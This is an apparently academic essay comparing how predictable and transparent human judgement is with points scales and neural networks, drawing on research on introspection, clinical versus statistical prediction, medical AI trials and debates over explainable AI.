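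About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the averages were still 0.75 and 0.82 without them. The reported weights resemble the coefficients in the hospital's linear model for readmissions. Anyone can read the model's coefficients, but the researchers needed a hundred choices from each person to confirm the reports. The task also suited self-report because a table listed every relevant feature and the stakes were low. Morris and colleagues note that people may do worse in social choices, where they may not want to know or admit their own biases.

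Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025) tested this kind of awareness more directly in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?* They gave 727 people tasks that induce 11 well-known biases, such as the pull of an arbitrary number on a later estimate. People's reports of how much each bias had affected them correlated with its actual effect at 0.3 to 0.45. *Awareness of Implicit Attitudes Revisited*, by Goedderz, Rahmani Azad and Hahn, combined 17 replications in which people correctly predicted the pattern of their own results on tests of automatic attitudes towards social groups. However, the original author ran or closely supervised all 17 replications.

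Nisbett and Wilson therefore seem to have been too pessimistic. But a correlation of 0.45 accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in how strongly the biases affected people. A doctor can probably say fairly well how much weight she gives to a patient's age and previous admissions, but she is likely to be worse at reporting influences she was not looking for, such as the patient she saw just before.

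### Reading other people

An honest account of someone's reasons is useful only if listeners can tell it from a dishonest one. In *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (2006), Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined results from 206 documents covering 24,483 judges. The judges watched, heard or read statements and decided whether each was a lie, without special training or equipment. They were right 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They judged 61% of true statements correctly, but only 47% of lies. Police officers and other professionals did about as well as students.

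Students who tell trivial lies in a laboratory may have little reason to look nervous. Bond and DePaulo found that people with a strong motive to be believed looked more deceptive whether they were lying or telling the truth.

If 5 in every 100 statements a doctor hears are lies, and she judges statements as accurately as the people in these experiments, she will catch two or three of the lies and wrongly suspect about 37 of the 95 true statements. Only about 6% of her suspicions will be correct. She would make far fewer mistakes by believing everyone, which is roughly what most people do. In *How People Really Detect Lies* (2002), Hee Sun Park, Timothy Levine and colleagues asked students to recall a lie they had uncovered. Most had learned of it from other people, physical evidence or a confession, often long after the lie, and had got little help from the liar's face.

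People also have trouble forecasting what others will do under unusual pressure. In Stanley Milgram's experiments at Yale University in the early 1960s, an experimenter told volunteers to give a man in another room an electric shock whenever he made a mistake in a memory test, and to raise the voltage each time. The man was Milgram's accomplice and received no shocks. According to Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the last switch, marked 450 volts. Milgram had described the experiment to 14 psychology students, who expected about 1% to go that far. He later asked psychiatrists about a version in which the man demands to be released. They expected about one person in a thousand to reach the end, but 25 of 40 did.

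Jerry Burger repeated part of the experiment in *Replicating Milgram* (2009), stopping everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. At that point 70% were ready to continue, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Gina Perry and colleagues went through Milgram's archive for *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments* (2020) and found that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop. This makes the experiment a worse measure of how cruel people can be, but the forecasts still look bad. Even if half of the 26 men who obeyed had seen through the deception, about a third of the volunteers would have obeyed while believing the shocks were real.

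The forecasters seem to have thought about the volunteers' characters and overlooked how strongly the situation affected them. When two other supposed volunteers refused to continue, only 4 of 40 people went to the end. Nisbett and Wilson describe a similar oversight in experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, who found that a person was less likely to help someone in distress when more bystanders were present. Participants denied that the others had influenced them, and people who only heard the experiments described predicted that bystanders would make no difference.

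Observers do better when they have a long record of someone's behaviour. In the study of homes and films, the researchers showed observers all 100 of a participant's choices and paid them to work out the weights behind those choices. The observers' answers correlated with the fitted weights at about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. They did worse than the participants themselves, but they learned a good deal from the choices alone. A long record can evidently partly substitute for insight, provided the person keeps behaving in the same way.

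### How far a person's record carries

Personality psychologists long disputed whether people behave consistently across situations. In *Personality and Assessment* (1968), Walter Mischel reviewed decades of research and found that people's behavior in one situation seldom correlates above about 0.3 with their behavior in another. One of his main examples came from the 1920s, when Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of schoolchildren chances to cheat, lie or steal. The average correlation between two of the honesty tests was about 0.23. If honesty follows a bell curve, a child who is more honest than average in one such test has only about a 57% chance of being more honest than average in another. Mischel concluded that broad traits such as honesty are poor guides to particular actions.

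Seymour Epstein replied in *The Stability of Behavior* (1979) that Mischel was looking at single acts, which depend on mood, luck and other passing influences. These influences tend to cancel out over many occasions. In one of Epstein's studies, students kept daily records of their feelings and behaviour for about a month. Correlations between two single days were usually below 0.3, but when Epstein compared the average of the odd-numbered days with that of the even-numbered days, many of the correlations exceeded 0.8.

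A standard formula in the theory of testing shows why. If single occasions correlate with each other at r, two averages, each taken over n occasions, correlate at

R = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.3 and n = 14, R is 4.2 / 4.9, or about 0.86. Mischel's low figure and Epstein's high one can therefore both be true of the same people.

The formula also shows a limit to Epstein's reply, because we can know very well what someone is like on average and still be quite uncertain about what they will do next. If a doctor makes the wrong decision today, a good average over the next fortnight doesn't help today's patient. On the same assumptions, the average of 14 days correlates with any one further day at only about 0.51, and even an endless record could not raise this above 0.55, the square root of 0.3.

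Mischel and Philip Peake raised another difficulty in *Beyond Déjà Vu in the Search for Cross-Situational Consistency* (1982). They observed 63 college students on 19 measures of conscientiousness, such as punctuality and the neatness of their notes. When they averaged each behaviour over repeated occasions, its correlation with itself over time rose to about 0.65, but the average correlation between different behaviours was still only about 0.13. Epstein's supporters replied that some of the 19 measures had little to do with a single trait. But if the figures are roughly right, a student who is more punctual than average this month has about a 73% chance of being more punctual than average next month, but only a 54% chance of having neater notes than average.

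Mischel and Yuichi Shoda later proposed that people are consistent within particular kinds of situations. Observers at a summer camp found that one child regularly became aggressive when an adult warned him, while another did so when other children teased him. Someone who knows these patterns can predict each child much better than someone who knows only which of them is more aggressive overall. But an observer has to see the child in each situation to learn the patterns, because knowing how he reacts to teasing helps little in predicting how he will react to a warning.

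A hospital faces the same limit with its doctors. A doctor's ten years of sound decisions about which patients can go home are good evidence about her next such decision, but much weaker evidence about how she would behave if a manager pressed her to falsify a waiting list. AI researchers call this kind of change in circumstances distribution shift, and a long record is no better a safeguard against it for people than for neural networks.

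### From familiar people to people in general

In *The Weirdest People in the World?* (2010), Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan questioned how far strangers resemble the people we know. They cited a survey of leading psychology journals in which 96% of participants came from Western industrialised countries, home to about 12% of the world's population. They called these participants WEIRD, for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic, and reviewed evidence that such people are often unusual.

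In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. American students commonly offer 40% to 50% and often refuse very low offers. The Machiguenga of the Peruvian Amazon offered about 26% on average and hardly ever refused. In two societies in Papua New Guinea, people often refused offers of more than half, probably because accepting a large gift there brings a burdensome obligation. An American who predicted other people's choices by imagining what she would do herself would not have expected anyone to refuse a generous offer.

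Some findings do seem to hold across cultures. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated 28 psychological experiments with more than 15,000 people in 36 countries and territories. About half the effects failed to replicate, but those that did replicate varied little between WEIRD and less WEIRD samples. However, most of the experiments could be run in a classroom or online, and many participants were students, who may be more alike across countries than the general population is. The safest conclusion is that likeness is good evidence for some behaviour and poor evidence for other behaviour, and that we often can't tell which without testing.

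The same uncertainty affects the experiments on self-knowledge and obedience. Nisbett and Wilson's participants were mostly students in Michigan, Milgram's volunteers came from around New Haven, Connecticut, and the people who chose homes and films were all American. People elsewhere may make larger or smaller errors.

Professional training does not reliably make people better at predicting what large groups will do. In *Insights into the Accuracy of Social Scientists' Forecasts of Societal Change* (2023), Igor Grossmann and colleagues described two forecasting tournaments they had organised. In the first, which started in May 2020, 86 teams predicted monthly changes in measures such as life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias in the United States, for up to a year ahead. Six months later, 120 teams made further forecasts. On average, the social scientists were no more accurate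 than the combined guesses of 802 members of the public, or than simple statistical rules such as assuming that the future would match the historical average.

Forecasting was hard in the first months of a pandemic, so the tournaments may understate how well social scientists can forecast in a calmer year. Still, an expert who understood how people respond to upheaval should have had an advantage over a rule that ignored the pandemic. The more accurate teams tended to use simple models, build on past data and have expertise in the particular subject, which are mostly the habits of people who rely on a track record.

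### Why everyday prediction works

These results seem to conflict with ordinary life, in which strangers usually drive past each other safely and pharmacists usually hand over the right tablets. One explanation is that we seldom need to know what people are thinking to predict what they will do. A patient can expect a nurse to check his name before an injection because that is part of a nurse's job. Nurses differ greatly in temperament, but their training and the ward's routine limit how much those differences affect their work.

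Shared norms also make people predictable outside organisations. People queue, keep to one side of the road and answer when someone greets them, and those who don't can expect disapproval. Where disapproval is not enough, institutions add audits, contracts and penalties. People also make themselves predictable on purpose, by making promises and, on one philosophical view, by giving reasons that they then feel bound to act on. In all these cases we predict correctly because norms, penalties or commitments keep behaviour steady, and our predictions are likely to get worse when they no longer do. Norms and roles can also sustain undesirable behaviour, as when Milgram's volunteers did what they thought a helpful research assistant should do.

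Long acquaintance brings us closer to knowing the individual. A ward sister who has worked with a doctor for years has learned how the doctor behaves when tired, rushed or contradicted. But acquaintance helps us predict people mainly in situations like those we have seen them in. In *Predicting Personality and Behavior* (1991), Randall Colvin and David Funder compared students' friends with strangers who had watched the students on video for about five minutes. The friends' descriptions of the students' personalities agreed better with the students' own, but the friends were no better at predicting how a student would behave in another filmed conversation. The strangers had seen less of the student, but in a situation very similar to the one they had to predict.

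We thus have good reason to trust a nurse who has given out the evening medicines correctly for years to do so again tonight. That trust is based on her record, her work routine and the penalties for carelessness, and it would be nearly as well justified if we had no idea how she thinks. The experiments give much less support to trust based on judging whether a stranger is sincere, or on a colleague's good character in a situation nobody has seen her handle. A hospital cannot learn how its staff will behave under a bullying director, or in the first week of an epidemic, by asking them, because they may not know themselves.

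Being like other people does give us one advantage in predicting them that we lack with neural networks. We know from our own lives that people get tired, lose concentration and defer to authority, so a hospital can limit shifts and require second opinions before anyone has made a mistake. But knowing when people tend to fail falls far short of knowing, step by step, how a particular doctor reaches a decision. A hospital that uses a points scale does know the steps, so it can work out before an epidemic what score any patient would get during one, though not whether the score would be right.

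## Accuracy studies: explicit rules against human judgement

A hospital can test whether its doctors or a points scale better predict which patients will return. Psychologists have run such comparisons since the first half of the twentieth century. They give people and a formula information about the same cases, collect a prediction from each, and check the predictions against what later happened. In this literature, "clinical" prediction means that a person, such as a doctor or a loan officer, weighs the facts in her head. "Mechanical" or "statistical" prediction means that a fixed procedure, such as a points scale or a neural network, combines them.

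### The comparisons since 1954

In *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons between formulas and human judges at predicting outcomes such as which students would get good grades and which prisoners would break parole. The formulas did at least as well as the people in nearly all of them. By 1965 Meehl knew of only one study in which the clinicians had predicted better, and the psychologist Lewis Goldberg disputed that one, according to Dawes in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979).

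Thirty years later, Grove and Meehl reviewed 136 studies in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* and found mechanical prediction almost always equal or superior to human judgement. In the full meta-analysis, which William Grove and colleagues published in 2000, formulas were clearly better in about half the studies, people were clearly better in eight, and the rest were roughly ties. On average the formulas were about 10% more accurate. The usual summary that formulas beat experts is therefore slightly too strong, but a tie still favours the formula in practice because it costs almost nothing to apply.

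The gap is wider in hiring. *Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) combined 25 samples from 17 studies in which experts and formulas judged applicants from much the same information. The formulas' predictions of job performance correlated with later performance at 0.44, and the experts' at 0.28. For students' grades the figures were 0.58 and 0.48. If ratings and performance follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.44 means picking the better of two applicants about 65% of the time, and 0.28 means about 59%, both only modestly better than the 50% expected by chance. The experts did worse than the formulas even though they knew the jobs and organisations and, in many of the studies, had more information about the applicants than the formula used. However, when Kuncel and colleagues made the strictest allowance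 for formulas doing worse on new applicants, the formulas' advantage disappeared for two of the five kinds of outcome.

In medical diagnosis, by contrast, *A Systematic Review of Studies Comparing Diagnostic Clinical Prediction Rules* (Sanders, Doust and Glasziou, 2015) found no rule that produced both fewer missed diagnoses and fewer false alarms than doctors. The review covered 31 studies that tested published diagnostic rules against doctors seeing the same patients, which gave 46 comparisons. In 36 of them, the rule and the doctors missed a similar share of diagnoses. The rule missed more in eight and fewer in two, and in those two it also raised more false alarms.

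One of those two comparisons suggests that the methods differed mainly in how cautious they were. It covered 8,138 emergency patients who might have had a blood clot in the lung. Doctors put 67% of them at low risk, and 3.0% of that group turned out to have a clot. A rule called PERC cleared only 24% of the patients, and 1.3% of those had one. PERC is safer because it is more cautious, and a doctor who cleared fewer patients would miss fewer clots too. Sanders and colleagues think most of the differences they found come from where each method sets its threshold. Meehl's successors mostly used correlations, which measure how well a method ranks cases, regardless of threshold. A rule could therefore rank patients better than doctors do and still look no better in a comparison of yes-or-no diagnoses.

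The medical studies also have weaknesses, some of which may favour the doctors and others the rules. In many of them, doctors filled in a form listing the findings the rule used, which may have made them more systematic than usual. Most had a high or unclear risk of bias in at least two respects. In two of the three studies of ankle injuries, the rule appeared less efficient than doctors. Yet in a randomised trial, doctors using that rule ordered X-rays for 79% of patients, against 99.6% for doctors relying on their own judgement. The doctors in the smaller studies probably knew that their patients would get an X-ray anyway, so they risked nothing by saying that none was needed. *Systematic review of the effects of care* (Sanders, Rathbone and colleagues, 2017) later collected 27 randomised trials of care with and without diagnostic rules, but in most of these the main outcome was doctors'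 decisions rather than patients' health.

### Why a crude formula is enough

One might expect a formula to win because statisticians have found the best weight for each fact. Dawes showed that the weights hardly matter. At the University of Oregon, an admissions committee rated applicants for graduate study in psychology, and the faculty later rated how the students had turned out. The committee's ratings correlated with the later ones at 0.19. A formula with fitted weights for exam score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college reached 0.38 on students it had not been fitted to. When Dawes put the three facts on a common scale and simply added them up, the correlation was 0.48. The committee's figure rests on only 23 students, so it could easily be too low or too high, but the same pattern appeared elsewhere:

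| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas fitted to the judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades (judges in Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades (judges in Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

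Even random weights did better than the judges, provided each fact counted in the right direction.

A small calculation shows why. Take two unrelated facts, X and Y, measured on the same scale. One formula counts Y double (X + 2Y) and the other counts X double (2X + Y). The formulas give opposite answers about which fact matters more, yet their results correlate at 0.80. If X and Y themselves correlate at 0.5, the correlation between the results rises to 0.93. Fitted weights also partly reflect accidents of the sample, and Dawes estimates that they need 15 or 20 cases for every fact in the formula before they reliably beat equal weights.

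People still have to choose the facts and know whether each one raises or lowers the prediction, and they are good at this. In a study of Hodgkin's disease, pathologists examined biopsies from 193 patients, coded what they saw and rated how severe each case was. Their overall ratings did not predict how long the patients survived, but a formula that combined the features they had coded did.

### Beating a judge with her own formula

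The row on psychosis and neurosis comes from Goldberg's *Man Versus Model of Man* (1970). He used ratings that 29 clinical psychologists had made of 861 psychiatric patients from personality-test profiles with 11 scores each. He fitted a linear formula to each psychologist's ratings, without using the true diagnoses. Each formula contained only that psychologist's way of weighing the scores, but by Dawes's count it was more accurate than the psychologist in 26 of the 29 cases. The formulas were also usually more accurate when Goldberg built them from a small set of patients and compared them with the psychologists on the rest.

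The lens model, which goes back to the psychologist Egon Brunswik, explains how this is possible. Suppose a doctor scores patients for risk from a list of cues such as age and past admissions. A statistician fits one linear formula to what happened to the patients and another to the doctor's scores. The doctor's accuracy is then

r = G·Re·Rs + C·√(1 − Re²)·√(1 − Rs²)

where

- r is the correlation between her scores and the outcomes;
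- Re is the correlation between the outcomes and the formula fitted to them, which measures how predictable the outcomes are from the cues;
- Rs is the correlation between her scores and the formula fitted to them, which measures how closely she follows a fixed weighting;
- G is the correlation between the two formulas' predictions, and equals 1 if her weights are as good as the best ones;
- C is the correlation between what the two formulas leave unexplained, and is positive if she tends to depart from her usual weighting in the right cases.

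The equation follows from splitting the scores and the outcomes each into a weighted sum of the cues and a remainder. The usual fitting method makes each remainder uncorrelated with every cue, and so with both weighted sums. The only possible correlations are then between the two sums, which gives the first term, and between the two remainders, which gives the second. Replacing the doctor with her own formula removes her remainder, so Rs becomes 1, the second term vanishes, and the accuracy is G·Re.

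Suppose her weights are nearly ideal (G = 0.95), Re and Rs are both 0.7, and C is 0. She scores 0.95 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 0.47, while her formula scores 0.95 × 0.7, or about 0.67. To match the formula, she would need another 0.20 from the second term. The two square roots in that term multiply to 0.51, so C would have to be at least about 0.39.

Values that high are rare. Goldberg's psychologists averaged G = 0.68, Re = 0.46, Rs = 0.77 and C = 0.08, and would have needed a C of about 0.13 to match their formulas. In *Determinants of linear judgment*, Karelaia and Hogarth gathered figures for 259 judgement tasks from 78 papers. Drawing on that work, Kuncel and colleagues describe C as typically zero or very small.

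A judge may have a low Rs because she is inconsistent, or because she consistently follows a rule that no weighted sum can reproduce, such as treating a high score on one scale as alarming only when another is low. Goldberg's data help distinguish these explanations. When he averaged all 29 psychologists' ratings of each patient, the correlation with the diagnosis rose from 0.28 to 0.35, and the formula fitted to the averaged ratings did slightly worse, at 0.33. Averaging cancels out individual lapses but keeps any insight that the psychologists share. Most of what the formulas removed was therefore noise from tiredness, distraction and mood.

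Kaufmann and Wittmann (2016), in *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models*, pooled 35 studies of this kind and found that formulas fitted to judges were more accurate than the judges overall, with no clear difference between experts and novices. Some judges did better than their formulas, including agency managers who predicted which life-insurance salesmen would succeed and polygraph examiners who judged whether suspects were lying.

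If consistency explains the result, the doctor's formula would be just as accurate with its contents hidden. A trained neural network is also consistent, because it is a fixed function. Seventy years of comparisons therefore support mechanical prediction over unaided judgement. They give a hospital no reason to prefer a points scale to a neural network, although people often cite them in favour of simple rules.

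### MYCIN and the rules of experts

In the 1970s researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program to advise on antibiotics for serious infections. It had several hundred rules, compared with the handful in a points scale. Each rule was an if–then statement that linked findings about the patient to a conclusion, and physicians could ask the program to justify its advice. Like Goldberg's formulas, MYCIN drew largely on experts' judgement, but the researchers obtained this by asking the experts, and added information from published cases and hospital records.

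In *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice*, Yu, Fagan and colleagues (1979) tested the program on ten difficult cases of meningitis. Each case had ten prescriptions, one each from MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, three less senior people and the doctors who had originally treated the patient. Eight outside specialists rated all 100 prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They rated 65% of MYCIN's prescriptions acceptable, compared with an average of 55.5% for the Stanford specialists, 62.5% for the best of those specialists and 30% for a medical student. MYCIN never failed to cover a treatable infection, but neither did three of the specialists or the original doctors.

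MYCIN received only two more favourable ratings out of 80 than the best specialist, so the safest reading is that it performed like a good specialist. Yu and colleagues credit its performance partly to never forgetting a rare disease and checking the same risk factors every time, which is again a matter of consistency. The study also shows that experts can disagree a good deal about the right answer. In one case, four of the eight raters prescribed penicillin alone, as MYCIN did, and the other four marked that answer as unacceptable.

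### Facts the rule leaves out

Meehl himself described the best-known case for overruling a formula. In his example, a formula predicts from a professor's habits that he will go to the cinema on Friday night, but anyone who knows that he broke his leg on Thursday should ignore the prediction. No list of cues can include every such fact, and a person recognises that a broken leg matters without having seen a professor with one.

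Many of the lens-model experiments could not have detected this ability, because the judges saw only the paper profiles on which the formula was based. The small values of C in those experiments show that people seldom find hidden patterns in the listed cues, but they are much weaker evidence on whether people notice decisive facts outside the list. The hiring studies are better evidence, because the experts often knew more than the formula used and still predicted worse. Doctors making a diagnosis can see and question the patient, which may be one reason why they were about as accurate as the rules.

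In practice, people treat too many cases as exceptions to the rule. Suppose a points scale makes yes-or-no predictions and is right for 80% of patients. A doctor who overrules it at random will, on average, spoil four correct predictions for each error she fixes. Overruling improves accuracy only if the scale would have been wrong in more than half the cases she picks. Judges in American courts are also allowed to overrule risk scores, and the results depend on which cases they choose.

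A change in circumstances is harder to deal with than a single odd case, but Kuncel and colleagues doubt that it favours human judgement. They argue that a weighted sum keeps most of its accuracy when the right weights shift, and fails badly only if a cue begins to predict the opposite outcome, which they say no study of hiring has ever recorded. This may not hold in medicine. In an epidemic, living alone might change from a risk to a protection, and the hospital's points scale would still add a point for it. A nurse who thought of this could remove the item the same day because the scale is readable, but she could not do the same with a network, because its use of that fact is hidden in its weights.

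Daniel Kahneman had spent his career studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters and other professionals whose instincts were often excellent. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, Kahneman and Klein (2009) agreed on two conditions for trusting intuition. The environment must contain reliable cues to what will happen, and the person must have had a real chance to learn them through long practice and quick, clear feedback. An environment can meet the first condition and still involve a lot of luck, as poker does. An expert's confidence is a poor guide to whether their intuition deserves trust, since people can be very sure of judgements that meet neither condition.

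An anaesthetist who gives too much of a drug sees the patient's blood pressure fall within minutes. A doctor who sends a patient home too early may learn of the mistake weeks later, or never if the patient goes to another hospital. By these conditions, we should trust the anaesthetist's intuition much more than the doctor's. The conditions also help explain the studies above, because psychologists who predict success in graduate school or a job wait years for an answer and never find out how the people they turned down would have done. To apply the conditions, we need to know an expert's training and track record, but not how she thinks.

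### Whether a readable model costs accuracy

The older studies compared people with formulas and did not test black boxes, so they don't show whether a readable model can be as accurate as an unreadable one. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018), a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that it can, mainly for structured data, meaning tables of meaningful facts such as age, diagnosis and number of admissions. She thinks that for most problems of this kind, many different models are about equally accurate, so there is likely to be one among them that a person can follow. Dawes's finding that very different weights give similar predictions is a simple example of the same idea. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) adds that most people who use machine learning never try to build an interpretable model, so the popularity of black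 boxes is not evidence that they are needed.

Later comparisons largely support her on structured data. Evangelia Christodoulou and colleagues (2019) reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression, a standard method that turns a weighted sum into a probability. In the 145 comparisons with a low risk of bias, machine learning had no advantage on average. It did better in the 137 with a high risk of bias, which suggests that careless testing explains some of its reputation. In 2025, Sven Kruschel and colleagues tested seven kinds of additive model, which draw a separate curve for each fact and add up the results, against seven common alternatives on 20 datasets. They found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability.

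In an earlier test of the question the hospital faces, Rich Caruana and colleagues (2015) predicted which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. Their additive model ranked a patient who returned as higher risk than one who did not about 78% of the time, and so did the best black box they tried. But the model used nearly 4,000 facts about each patient. Like the thousand-node decision tree that Ferrario and Loi describe, it is open to inspection but too large for anyone to follow. A model may therefore have to give up much of its readability to match a black box in accuracy. How much it has to give up depends on the problem. Julia Dressel and Hany Farid (2018) predicted re-arrest from only age and number of previous convictions, about as accurately as a commercial score that American courts use.

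Rudin's case is weaker for photographs, scans and free text, in which a single pixel or word means little alone. Her proposals for images include networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of labelled examples. The user can see which parts matched, but a neural network still computes what counts as a match, so the central step is as opaque as before. If the useful information about a patient is in the doctors' notes, a person or a program has to extract facts from them before a readable formula can add them up.

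### Opaque models against experts

Neural networks have made the most progress on these kinds of material. The strongest evidence from real patients comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening led by the radiologist Kristina Lång. It randomly assigned more than 105,000 women either to the usual reading of their scans by two radiologists or to a procedure in which a neural network scored each scan and most scans then went to a single radiologist. In results published in 2025, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the network and 5.0 without it, with hardly any more false alarms and 44% fewer readings. In 2026 the team reported on cancers found between screenings, which are often ones that the screening missed. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women in the network group and 1.76 in the other. The difference could be due to chance, but the results were enough to show that the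 network had not made screening less safe. The trial tested radiologists together with a network, so it does not show how the network would do alone.

Other studies have compared language models with doctors. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), Harsha Nori and colleagues at Microsoft turned 304 difficult published cases into exercises that required asking questions and ordering tests before giving a diagnosis. A system built on OpenAI's o3 model was right in 80% of cases, and in 85.5% when cost was not a constraint. Twenty-one experienced doctors averaged 20%. The size of the gap is misleading, because the doctors were generalists working on cases that would normally go to specialists, and they were not allowed to use search engines or ask colleagues. Peter Brodeur and colleagues used the records of fewer than 80 real emergency patients from a Boston hospital. Using the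 information recorded by the time of triage, an earlier OpenAI model, considerably weaker than newer ones, gave the correct diagnosis or one very close to it for about two-thirds of the patients, while two attending physicians did so for roughly 55% and 50%.

These results weaken one common argument for explicit rules. When the alternative to a formula was a fallible expert, a hospital could have both accuracy and transparency, so it didn't need to ask which was its reason for choosing the formula. MYCIN comes closest to a readable program that diagnoses from a full clinical picture, and it needed hundreds of handwritten rules to cover a few kinds of infection. Nobody has produced a readable rule that interprets mammograms as well as the best networks do, so a hospital that insisted on one would probably miss cancers that those networks would catch.

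For predicting readmission, where the facts fit in a table, a readable model seems to be as accurate as an opaque one, or nearly so, and the hospital may as well use a model that its staff can check and correct. Where there is a real gap in accuracy, the hospital knows its size on past cases but not how much readability would help. That depends mostly on whether staff would catch faults before or after conditions change, which the hospital would have to judge.

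## The dispute over one standard of transparency for people and machines

In 2018 a British House of Lords committee said that no AI system with a substantial effect on a person's life should be used unless it could fully explain its decisions, even if this delayed the use of neural networks. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) object in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that such rules set a double standard. They argue that people are opaque too, yet we accept quite simple reasons from them, so the same kind of reasons should be enough from machines.

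### Dennett's three stances

Their argument uses the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between three ways of explaining what something does. From the physical stance, we explain it by the physics and chemistry of its parts. From the design stance, we ignore the physics and ask what the parts are for and how they work together. A child who knows what each button on a video recorder does can operate it without knowing anything about electronics. From the intentional stance, we treat the thing as an agent and explain its behaviour by its beliefs and desires. For example, we might say that Mary stayed at home on Saturday night because she overspent last week and is saving for a house. This explanation is short and useful, and a record of her brain activity would add nothing her friends want to know.

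Mechanistic transparency explains a system from the design stance, while folk psychology explains behavior from the intentional stance. Zerilli and colleagues point out that nobody requires a judge or an official to explain a decision from the design stance. People who ask for a reason usually want to know which few factors mattered most and why the decision went one way rather than another, so a longer, more technical answer would serve them worse.

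They recommend similar explanations for machines. For example, a car insurer's program might show a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than a tenth of her driving at night. A second program can often find this by varying the inputs and recording the output, without looking inside the network. This explanation is post hoc, and the proposal depends on such explanations being about as good as the reasons people give.

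### Whether people and machines are equally opaque

Much of the evidence about people comes from courts. A review of psychological and legal research found that prejudicial news coverage affects judges about as much as jurors. Judges may decide which outcome is fair first and look for a precedent afterwards, and higher courts seldom overturn a judge's opinion of whether a witness was honest. The experiments on self-knowledge only partly support this picture, because people reported the facts they had deliberately weighed much more accurately than the biases that had affected them.

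A machine's explanation can fail in a different way, by citing a factor the machine did not use. Peters (2022), in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons*, imagines a network that predicts which prisoners will reoffend. Age and ethnicity are correlated in the records. An explanation program reports that a prisoner's age decided the result, when the network had used ethnicity. Because of the correlation, the explanation still predicts many of the network's outputs correctly.

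This example is awkward for a standard that John Zerilli proposed in a later paper. He suggested that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict a system's outputs much better than chance, and at least as well as people's reasons predict their decisions. Peters knew of no study that had made the second comparison. Even an explanation that met this standard could name the wrong factor, and a prisoner who suspects discrimination needs to know which factor the system actually used. *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations* (2025) adds that a reason, in the ordinary sense, belongs to someone with recognisable beliefs and concerns. It warns that if developers present a program's output as the network's reasons, users may expect too much of it and rely on it too heavily.

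Zerilli and colleagues also assume that requiring transparency would greatly reduce accuracy, because readable models tend to be less accurate than deep networks. But their main examples are parole, loans and insurance, where most of the useful facts fit in a table, and later comparisons found that readable models lose little or no accuracy on such data. A regulator who insists on a readable model for these decisions holds machines to a higher standard than people, but developers can easily meet it. Their objection is stronger for mammograms, where the same requirement would probably lead to more deaths.

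They would accept a stricter standard for machines that became much more accurate and fair than people, because they think regulators should get the best out of such machines. The same reasoning ought to apply to transparency. They set this aside because, as far as they knew, nobody writing on explainable AI had argued that machines could be more transparent than people. But a points scale is plainly more transparent than a person.

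### When a machine breaks down

In 2022 Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh defended a double standard, arguing that some situations require an explanation at the design level. They suspect that this is so whenever a technical detail makes an artefact malfunction. One example is the crashes of two Boeing 737 MAX airliners in 2018 and 2019, which killed 346 people. Software on the plane lowered its nose when a sensor indicated that it was close to stalling, and in both crashes the sensor was wrong. From the intentional stance, the software "believed" the plane was stalling and "wanted" to save it. That describes its behaviour reasonably well but doesn't help prevent another crash. Investigators needed to know that the software relied on only one of the plane's two sensors, and that it could push the nose down again after the pilots had raised it.

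Defenders of a single standard can reply that, with people as with machines, we look at the mechanism when ordinary reasons no longer make sense of the behaviour. If a careful doctor suddenly starts making reckless decisions, her colleagues may stop asking for her reasons and send her for a brain scan. Defenders can also distinguish between audiences. A patient who was refused treatment doesn't need a circuit diagram, but someone investigating the decision might. Draft guidance on the European Union's data protection law made a similar distinction. It said complex mathematical explanations were generally irrelevant to individuals, but that organisations should provide them where experts need them to check a decision.

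This reply answers the charge of unfairness but gives up much of the practical conclusion. Investigators can examine a failed system at the design level only if its makers have kept it open to examination, so regulators have good reason to require this before anything goes wrong. Günther and Kasirzadeh also mention, but don't develop, the idea that people's right to privacy, which machines lack, could be a reason for a double standard. Even if a scanner could reveal how a doctor reached her decisions, we might refuse to use it to protect her privacy.

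### Reasons as commitments

Peters accepts that people often invent their reasons, but argues that an invented reason can become true afterwards. Suppose a manager says she rejected an applicant for lack of experience. If she hires someone equally inexperienced the next day, her colleagues will accuse her of inconsistency, so she has a motive to decide future cases in line with what she said. Philosophers call this mindshaping. On this view, saying "I believe this" or "that was my reason" is partly a commitment to think and act accordingly. A program that explains a network's output makes no such commitment, because it does not influence how the network decides the next case.

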